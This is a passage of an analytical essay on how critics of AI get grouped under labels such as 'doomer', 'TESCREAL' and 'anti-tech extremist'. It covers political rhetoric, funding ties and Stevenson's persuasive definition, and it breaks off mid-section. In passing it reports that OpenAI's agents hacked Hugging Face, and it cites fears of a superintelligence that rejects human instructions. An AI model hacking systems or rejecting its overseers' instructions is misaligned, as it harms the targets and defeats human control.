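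An error in one claim can reasonably lower our trust in another if the same person made both. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* accuses the industry of exploiting workers and natural resources. A hostile review in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that Hao had to correct a water-use figure for a Chilean data center that was off by a factor of 1,000. Readers then have good reason to check her other figures, but no new reason to doubt an auditor who had no part in the book. Even the reviewer called Hao's point about electricity "more substantial."

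### The enemies of progress

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Under the heading "The Enemy," he wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" had been attacking technology and life for six decades "under varying names." He listed twelve, including "existential risk," "tech ethics," "trust and safety," "sustainability," "risk management" and "the limits of growth." Some of these names refer to routine and unrelated work, since trust and safety teams remove child-abuse images from websites and every bank does risk management. Andreessen said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and that many of the ideas came from communism, but he didn't trace any of the twelve to it. The twelve have little clearly in common except that each can be a reason to build something more slowly or differently.

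Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Marc Andreessen had answered five such worries separately: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help criminals. He argued that AI could not want to kill anyone because it is not alive, that fears about jobs wrongly assume a fixed amount of work, and that existing laws already covered most crimes people might commit with AI. An economist could refute his argument about jobs without affecting his argument about crime.

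Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to large audiences online, wrote about an "anti-AI coalition" in a letter to his readers in March 2026. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) describes a British study that tested which messages alarm people about AI. Ng reports that warnings of extinction largely failed, warnings about AI in warfare and environmental harm worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He expects the coalition to switch to whichever messages work.

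Ng is more careful than Andreessen. He says he respects people who are sincerely concerned about one effect of AI, even extinction, and that warfare, jobs and children's welfare each deserve serious attention. He objects to groups that choose their concerns based on opinion research. A reader could check this accusation of dishonesty by finding an organization that replaced one warning with another because it polled better, but Ng names none. The anti-AI coalition he describes also includes lobbyists, alarmist politicians, attention-seekers and big AI companies that want rules against their open-source rivals. Companies that sell AI are unlikely members of such a coalition, and they have no obvious reason to coordinate with people who worry about children.

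In The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, the writer for this conservative newsletter goes further. The piece puts together:

- Senator Bernie Sanders, whose committee staff warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade
- Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian, who compares AI with nuclear war
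- the scientists who set the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself

"The threat is interchangeable," the writer concludes, and the remedy is always central control.

The evidence that follows is all about jobs. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found a largely stable labor market, Anthropic's own study had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and Goldman Sachs expected only a small and temporary effect. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has already put millions of people out of work, though they can't settle a forecast for the next ten years. They have no bearing on what McKibben signed. The writer also complains that the prophecy is unfalsifiable, shortly after calling its central claim "testable right now." Both statements can be fair if the first is about extinction, which is very hard to test in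 advance, and the second is about unemployment, but a reader who has accepted that the threats are interchangeable will miss the difference.

### "Doomers" and the call to slow down

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has sometimes used "doomer" quite precisely. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong," referring to one forecast, that the leading model would improve itself so fast that it left every rival behind. Instead, he said, several companies had models of similar ability. That is evidence against the forecast, but people could still lose control more slowly, or to several systems at once.

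Sacks's case against Anthropic is about motive. Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about," but that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond any evidence. That October he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it wanted to frighten governments into writing rules that would hold back its competitors. Sacks had grouped unemployment, bioweapons and superintelligence together, but Anthropic had warned about all three, so it was fair to ask the company about all three. Whether Anthropic would profit from regulation is a separate question from whether the dangers are real.

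Sacks also worries that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He calls this scenario "Frankenstein." Anyone who applied "doomer" to everyone worried about losing control of AI would have to include him.

The word became much more common in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later, Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

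Trump called the idea "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports that he also alleged a "conspiracy" against AI and data centers and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers." But Anthropic needs data centers as much as any company, and City Journal notes that Anthropic had published a report on the enormous amount of electricity that future models would require. Trump's claim of a conspiracy puts local protesters on the same side as Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who wants the power plants and data centers they are trying to stop.

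Other officials limited their criticism to the people who made the proposal and what those people had said. Vice President JD Vance said that so many companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse." Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic," arguing that a serious cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits. He said he would support any company that chose to slow down by itself. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he says it makes no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thinks AI will end humanity.

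In its own attack on the proposal, The Dossier grouped together a much wider range of people. It described Amodei and Altman as "duopoly seekers" who, along with "their allies in the AI doomer world," wanted a United Nations for AI, a climate-style treaty with China and "unilateral disarmament." The last two demands contradict each other, because disarmament under a treaty that also binds China would not be unilateral. Readers can easily miss the contradiction in a list of things that "the doomers" want, since they may suppose that different doomers want different things.

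Another piece in The Dossier acknowledges two different camps, an "ideological" one in San Francisco that would rather halt AI entirely and a corporate one, led by Anthropic, that says its own careful management can contain the danger. It grants that most of these people are sincere and that there is no secret conspiracy, but groups them together because both camps supposedly want to put the right people in charge. It also says that "plenty" of doomers have advocated "terrorist-like behavior," without naming one. The label "doomer" thus covers both Amodei, who runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and supposed supporters of terrorism.

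### "Anti-tech extremism"

American intelligence offices have put an even wider range of people into one category. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published a bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center in the Philadelphia police through which local, state and federal police share intelligence. In December 2025 its analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but acknowledged that they had no specific information about any plan to attack one near Philadelphia.

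Some of the analysts' material was alarming. An anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad," after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and users of an online image board had discussed explosives. But the analysts' signs that the threat might be growing in the short term also included online calls for boycotts and protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills," along with small acts of vandalism. The criticism of bills would cover the neighbor in the table if enough people on her street complained about theirs.

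A police spokesman told The Intercept that such assessments do not characterize "lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct." He has a point, because listing something as an indicator does not accuse anyone of a crime, and large protests sometimes come before vandalism. But the analysts gave no evidence that people who complain about bills are more likely to attack anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed that the department had monitored social media posts criticizing data centers.

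An intelligence bureau in New York gave a similar warning, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a Wired investigation. The bureau wrote that AI may create a chaotic atmosphere in the next five years, which may fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity." Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that officials treat water shortages, job insecurity, surveillance and corporate power as "a single obstacle to technological advancement." The socialist magazine also groups critics together, though sympathetically, by presenting neighbors, artists, teachers and workers as one growing resistance.

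In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) describes how a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house that April. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams argues that apocalyptic language, much of it from technology executives, including Altman, makes such acts more likely.

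Two cases can't show how often that happens, but if Abrams is right, police have a reason to look for people who believe an apocalypse is approaching and are also drawn to violence. Neither case had anything to do with electricity bills. As Abrams says of the Zizians' leader, such people don't represent the wider community where they first encountered these ideas.

### The 2026 election campaigns

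When AI investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025, its leaders spoke of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they stay independent of the candidates. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes a rival network that favored stricter rules and received $20 million from Anthropic. By June 2026, the two networks had spent more than $37 million.

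Most of the ads did not group AI critics together, because they hardly mentioned AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma." Another, described by Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, supported a Texas Republican and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment" to beat China. The main exception was the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI safety rules. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* puts spending on negative ads against him at $5.7 million. Spending so much on one person could frighten legislators with different worries about AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thought this was the aim. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, she accuses the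 network of trying to keep lawmakers from "sticking their necks out on AI safety or tech industry regulation at all."

Candidates on the other side also had reasons to group different concerns about AI together. *Data centres to deepfakes*, by Birnbaum and Allison, reports that voters blamed AI for rising electricity bills and feared for their jobs. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who made AI a central part of his campaign, told them that "you can almost not make a better bogeyman" than the thought of robots taking over and of people losing their jobs. Those are two different fears, and a candidate can campaign on both without saying which one a proposed law would address. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the revolt against data centers more to electric bills than to abstract fears.

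### When grouping is fair

Grouping critics is sometimes reasonable. Everyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction endorsed the same sentence, so anyone who refutes it answers all of them. People may also support the same policy for different reasons. One senator might support a ban on new data centers to protect jobs and another to save water, but an economist who shows that the ban would do more harm than good answers both.

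Money and organization are the other good reason to put critics under one name. City Journal's *Inside the Left's Anti-Data Center Movement* shows chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America in several regions opposing data centers, alongside groups that oppose immigration enforcement, which uses data stored there. Astra Taylor, a member, told an online meeting that the cause was one of the biggest political opportunities she had ever seen. She was proposing a chain of equivalence in Laclau and Mouffe's original sense, with "the billionaire agenda" as the common opponent. City Journal can fairly treat those chapters as a coalition. But the same article reports that local environmental groups and historic preservationists led the early opposition in Virginia, and a Gallup poll that The Intercept cites found seven in ten Americans unwilling to live near a data center, most of whom can't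 be following the Democratic Socialists.

Anyone who groups critics can therefore ask three things:

- **Claim:** would the same evidence refute all of them?
- **Remedy:** do they want the same measure, so that one objection to it applies to all?
- **Organization:** do they share money or leadership closely enough for one to answer for another's conduct?

If two groups have something in common, that justifies criticizing them together only on that point. Two groups with the same donor may both have to explain how independent they are, but their forecasts can still differ, and refuting one would not refute the other.

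The Philadelphia bulletin fails on all three counts when it groups the neighbors with the anarchist blog. The neighbors allege high bills and want a lower bill or a different site, while the blog complains of screens that brainwash people and calls for smashing things. The Intercept's account of the bulletin mentions no shared money or leaders. The analysts could have kept a fair category by limiting it to people who call for attacks, whatever their politics, since those people share a remedy.

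The attacks on the September proposal are better. Coxon, Amodei and the older campaigners all say that AI could cause an enormous catastrophe, and proof that people can control much more capable systems would answer all of them. They disagree about the remedy, so an objection to choosing outside monitors from a small circle of friends applies to Amodei's plan and to Altman's support for it, but not to someone who wants every company to stop.

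The evidence on organization is mixed. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* notes that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, made AI safety a priority in 2016. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, reports that staff of three advocacy groups shared Coxon's resignation post within fifteen minutes. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first large round of investment, had recommended two of the groups, Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, for grants of $516,000 and more than $2 million in 2025. The writer concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The figures are a good reason to ask how independent those groups are of Anthropic's investors, but not to ask the same of AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms and whose *Position Paper* complains that effective altruism and longtermism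 receive "outsized resources."

Altman fits The Dossier's "duopoly" even less well. He backed Amodei's call, but OpenAI's president, Brockman, was a leading donor to the super PACs fighting the candidates Anthropic's side supported. OpenAI says it is independent of that network, and Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million that September. Even so, the two supposed partners had spent most of the campaign on opposite sides.

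## How AI ethics critics group safety advocates with the industry

Some critics of the AI industry group people who warn of catastrophe with the people racing to build AI. Krueger thinks ethicists who do this have mistaken safety researchers for accelerationists, but the best-known of them do it deliberately and give reasons. They include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who wrote that paper with her. Another is the philosopher Émile Torres, who told Truthout about having long held the outlook Torres now attacks.

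The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce AI's harm to society. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The case for putting the people who warn and the people who build in one camp has four premises:

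- Both came out of the same few intellectual movements.
- The same donors and investors paid for both.
- Both expect superintelligence soon and think it will decide humanity's future.
- Warnings of catastrophe help the companies, either as advertising or as a reason for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

There is good evidence that safety advocates and the AI industry share origins. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, told Mounk that Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman's first discussions about OpenAI in 2015 were about being safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

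The two sides also share some funders. The investor Peter Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute and invested early in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the Future of Life Institute's largest gift, worth about $665 million at the time, came from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

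In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the host debates Prakash Narayanan, an optimist who expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. They agree about how fast the technology is advancing, yet Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero." Bender (2026) rejects the view they share, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or about to exist.

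### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres made the fullest case for shared origins. They argued that a group of overlapping ideologies explained why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, and they formed the acronym from the initials of seven movements.

| Movement | Main idea | Some of its links to the others |
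|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Nick Bostrom co-founded its world association in 1998 |
| Extropianism | Science can extend life indefinitely and keep improving the human condition | Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote on its email list |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should make sure it turns out well | Yudkowsky wrote a statement of its principles |
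| Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel, who wrote its manifesto, popularized the term "AGI" and worked for Yudkowsky's institute |
| Rationalism, meaning the present-day internet community | People can learn to reason with fewer biases | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | It shares many members with the rationalists |
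| Longtermism | Improving the distant future is a key moral priority | It grew out of effective altruism and drew on Bostrom's work |

In this history, doomers and accelerationists are two branches of one movement. Torres had already described the split in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Both branches hoped that superintelligent AI would create a utopia in space. As the technology seemed to get closer, Yudkowsky and others began to fear that it would kill everyone first, while Marc Andreessen and others thought that very unlikely.

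Gebru and Torres trace the bundle further back, to the British and American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their argument for general readers in a piece also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave of eugenicists, in the early twentieth century, hoped to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and American states forcibly sterilized tens of thousands of people. The second wave, late in the century, relied on genetic technology and the choices of individual parents. The biologist Julian Huxley was a link between the first wave and transhumanism. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

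Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenic attitudes survived. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' email list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023. His 2002 list of possible threats to humanity included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. According to Gebru and Torres, racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups, while talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability.

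Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. An engineer can test a system built for a defined task because she knows what it is for and the conditions it will operate in, but nobody can do the same for a system meant to do everything. This argument doesn't depend on any of the history above, and Yudkowsky's supporters, who also want companies to stop building AGI, could accept it.

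### Replies to the thesis

The most common reply is that the movements' members disagree about too much to be grouped together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds all the others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never in his life met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who is a left-wing transhumanist, called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

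Gebru and Torres can partly answer this criticism. Globaia notes in a guide to their paper that not everyone associated with the movements holds every view, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. The thesis is about the ideas behind the race to AGI, and people who disagree can still share intellectual roots. Brennan grants that the term can help a confused outsider, who might read Yudkowsky or Andreessen without knowing anything about transhumanism. But a lawmaker who has to vote on a halt learns very little from hearing that both men are TESCREALists, because Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the most advanced AI, whereas Andreessen writes in his manifesto that preventing an AI that could have saved lives is a form of murder.

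A shared origin also doesn't show what people believe now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias. Using it doesn't make them eugenicists. A movement's history can be a good reason to look for old prejudices, but evidence that they survive has to come from what its members now say and do. Bostrom's email is evidence of his views in 1996, but it can't show what a safety researcher thinks about race thirty years later.

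The argument that the builders' attitudes lead to harmful systems is weaker still. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women. Too few such women in the training pictures could cause these errors, whatever the programmers thought of transhumanism. Two of the three companies they tested, IBM and Microsoft, were large technology businesses long before LessWrong existed. A broader version of the claim may be stronger. According to the Social Science Research Council's review of *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), Rua Williams finds eugenic thinking in the habit of sorting lives into worthy and unworthy. Someone can pick up that habit without belonging to any of the seven movements.

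Seth Lazar, the philosopher who wrote with Alondra Nelson on what safety should include, complained in 2026 that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in AI's history. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder." The dates support Lazar's point about history. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the first conference on artificial intelligence in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes that some early researchers expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. Both the ambition to build such machines and the fear of them are therefore older than most of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres could still be right that these movements revived both in the 2000s and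 found the money.

The acronym is also applied to people who reject it. One defender wrote that people might reasonably not want to be called TESCREALists, "though it doesn't change the fact that they are." A commenter answered that one could say the same of any slur. If accepting the label confirms the thesis, and rejecting it only shows that a person doesn't realize they belong, then no member's testimony can count against the thesis. This problem affects claims about individuals, but the historical claim can be tested, since a historian could find that the founders of the AGI companies got their goals and money from somewhere else.

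Grouping people together is fair if they share a claim, a remedy or an organization, and this grouping only partly meets that test. Doomers and accelerationists both believe that superintelligence can be built, so it is fair to criticize them together for that belief. But proof that it can't be built would not refute an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets. The members don't share a remedy, because some want a halt, some want no restraints at all, and others run companies that try to build AGI carefully. Grouping by organization is more justified when the subject is Thiel, Tallinn or the founding of DeepMind, but someone who has only posted on LessWrong isn't responsible for Thiel's or Tallinn's investments.

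### Bender and the "schism"

Newcomers are often surprised by how badly the AI ethics and AI safety research communities get on. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Aaronson admitted that until recently he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities despise each other.

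Bender objects to calling this a split. *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023) records what she told two journalists who asked her about the apparent "schism" in July 2023. Its opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, contrasts work on actual harms with fears inspired by "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue." In her account, the two sides were never one community. She describes them as separate lines of work, only one of which she would call scholarship, that reporters presented as two halves of a debate.

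The evidence mostly supports her on the history. Dean and colleagues found no common origin for the fields, and Albergotti remembered them as entirely separate. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, highlights two more figures from Roytburg and Miller's study of collaboration. In that study, 5% of papers account for 85% of the contact between the fields, and removing the top 1% of the authors who connect the fields leaves no connection between them. These figures describe recent papers, so they can't show how the fields were related earlier. Some people did have both concerns early on, as Amodei did in 2016.

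Her judgment that only one side is scholarship is a separate claim, which would have to rest on the quality of the research. It is hard to apply to work as close to ordinary machine learning as *Concrete Problems*. Separate origins also don't show that safety researchers belong with the industry, because two groups can both be separate from a third without belonging together.

### Warnings as advertising

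Critics who call the warnings marketing reason that anything able to destroy humanity must be enormously powerful, and that investors will pay for that power. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims but treats them as a reason for fear instead of hope. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* quotes a reviewer who thought a 2026 documentary gave doomers and accelerationists so much time that its first half resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology."

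Gebru has kept making this argument. In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she says that OpenAI uses complicated mathematical results to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence, which attracts investors and the media. She adds that politicians then write laws based on press releases without asking mathematicians. In a passage translated by the Japanese technology columnist yomoyomo (2026), she also compares AI with a bridge. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly and whether the builders had permits and inspections, not whether the bridge was conscious or why it decided to fall. Talk of a model that "went rogue" can let its makers avoid those questions.

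The comparison helps show who should answer for an accident, but it doesn't separate Gebru from everyone who fears extinction. Coxon also blamed the builders when he resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." Prospect quotes him in an article that sides with Bender, who laments that reporters too readily believe industry insiders, whether boosters or doomers, and put other critics in a "sceptics box." Her complaint about who gets airtime is fair, but it doesn't make Coxon's resignation a sales pitch, since a company would rarely advertise with that accusation.

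Anthropic's own warning to investors is harder to interpret. The columnist yomoyomo reports that the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing says advanced AI may pose existential risks, and sees this as a kind of sales talk. But the column also quotes the Japanese writer Masayuki Hatta, who points out that companies disclose risks for investors' benefit and may be preparing for future lawsuits. Hatta therefore doesn't accept the passage as proof that Anthropic takes safety seriously. These other reasons for disclosing risks also make the passage weak evidence of advertising.

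### Warnings as a case for rules, and for an arms race

In a column written after Amodei's September proposal, yomoyomo suspects that Amodei and the executives who backed it knew nobody could stop the race and wanted rules that would keep out latecomers, and even raises the possibility of a cartel among American companies. The column also quotes the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, who fears that uncritical reporting of the executives' warnings will lead to convenient regulation and barriers to entry. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the same thing, though he has little else in common with these critics. However, yomoyomo concedes that the executives may have been genuinely alarmed after a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

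California's bill SB 1047 is one test of the claim that big AI companies use fear to obtain regulation. The bill dealt with models that might cause mass casualties and applied only to those that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of its burden would have fallen on the largest companies. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI and Meta would have had little reason to fight the bill if they had been seeking such rules. The claim is more plausible for Anthropic, or for licensing rules that small companies would also have to follow.

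In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argues that the language of catastrophe also serves national security interests. American limits on chip exports are mostly about competing with China. Once people fear what would happen if China "won" the AI race, the limits look like safety measures, and few ask whether a more hostile rivalry might raise the risk of disaster. Wang thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "cold war" shut down debate about whose safety is at stake. He cites Kamala Harris, then vice president, who asked at the time of the Bletchley summit whether it isn't "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with an explicit deepfake.

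Spider's Web's *Dolina Krzemowa nagle przestraszyła się AI* (2026) argues that technology companies use fear of China to obtain tax relief, special legal treatment and subsidies for power supply. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru said that framing AI as a security issue does not help society, and she worries that it draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power. Jack Stilgoe of University College London likewise said that building rules around "a future fantasy" means losing sight of where the real power lies. However, survey experiments have found little evidence that warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms.

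Wang's criticism fits people who cite the risk of extinction as a reason to outrun China, but it fits poorly with those who want a treaty that includes China, or with Alex Turner, a safety researcher from the rationalist community. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner left over the company's contract with the Pentagon, which Turner said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner also complained that the people best known inside Google for caring about AI ethics had largely failed to act.

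### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that doomers had wanted to slow AI down but had only accelerated it. He thinks most of them meant well, and says he too wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

Marcus argues that people who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity. Politicians and investors believed these people because they seemed independent of the industry. The companies became very rich on a promise they hadn't kept, and the White House came to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus thinks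 the hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth pushed so hard.

His best evidence may be a February 2023 tweet by Altman that isn't in the essay. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing an opponent, but Mallaby's history of the companies supports his account of how they began.

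The later steps are less certain. People used ChatGPT because it was useful, and investors could see the revenue without hearing warnings about extinction. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, in 2017, well before most politicians were interested in language models. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception." That claim has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack, because doomers had long warned of systems that do things their makers never intended. The attack doesn't refute Marcus's main charge, since a correct warning can attract investors as easily as a mistaken one. But he offers no way to estimate how fast AI would have developed without the warnings, so he can't tell how much they added.

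## How the same word comes to praise or to condemn

David Krueger calls himself a doomer, and David Sacks uses the same word to dismiss people who share some of Krueger's fears. Attitudes to "safety" have changed. In 2023 the British government put the word in the title of the first in a series of international summits on AI, but at the Paris summit in 2025 the American vice president said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained how words gain and lose respect, and how a speaker can use the respect a word already has.

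### Persuasive definition

Stevenson distinguished a word's conceptual meaning, which is what it makes people think of, from its emotive meaning, which is the feelings it tends to arouse. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning while leaving its emotive meaning largely unchanged. Speakers use it, knowingly or not, to redirect people's approval or disapproval.

He imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant only well read and familiar with the arts. People admired those qualities, and after years of hearing the word in admiring tones, they responded warmly to the word itself. They also began to use it as a compliment for people who had only some of the qualities, so its meaning became vague. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that this was the "true" meaning of culture. Nobody had used the word in quite that way before,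 but anyone who accepted the definition would admire sensitive people more and well-read people less. Because the word was already vague, the change seemed natural, and listeners didn't notice that anyone was influencing them.

The same speaker could have kept the word's meaning and changed the feeling it carries, by calling culture fool's gold and sensitivity the real metal. Stevenson later called this a persuasive quasi-definition. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) gives the example of defining cowardice as a reasonable way of protecting oneself, one's family or one's goods, which makes the same behavior sound respectable.

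Sometimes a word becomes praise or an insult because people's attitudes toward what it describes have already changed. Stevenson's example was "fascist," which became an insult in the 1930s as people grew more hostile to what was happening in Germany. Nobody had to redefine the word, but once it was an insult, people could use it to persuade.

Readers can use this account without accepting Stevenson's wider theory that moral judgments express feelings instead of describing facts. As Oya (2021) points out in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, they need only accept that the feeling attached to a word can survive a change in what the word refers to.

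Philosophers disagree about whether persuasive definition is dishonest. Stevenson thought it could be legitimate. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" were denying him an honorable title, but they may also have been pointing out a real difference between his verse and Milton's. Richard Robinson called the technique "at best a mistake and at worst a lie," because listeners believe they are correcting their knowledge when they are changing their values. Douglas Walton treated a redefinition like any other argument, which people can accept or reject after hearing the reasons for it.

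One of Walton's examples was a definition of "wetlands" introduced under President George H. W. Bush, which left out some wet land so that investors could build on it. Anyone could check the definition's practical effect by looking at the land. Similarly, when a government renames an AI institute, we can compare what officials asked it to do before and after the change.

### How "neoliberalism" became an insult

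In *Neoliberalism*, Boas and Gans-Morse (2009) studied how scholars used a word that had changed from a term of praise to one of blame. They analyzed 148 articles published between 1990 and 2004 in nine journals of development, Latin American studies and comparative politics, all with "neoliberal" or a variant in the title or abstract. They each read a group of about ten articles separately, then compared their codings and settled any differences by discussion. They finished coding before they formed their hypotheses, but they don't report how often they disagreed.

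They first checked whether each article defined the word, and accepted even a passing use that tied it to particular policies. Even so, 102 of the articles (69%) offered no definition. That share rose from about 63% in 1990–1997 to 76% in 2002–2004. Of the articles that studied neoliberalism as a main cause or effect, 65% left it undefined.

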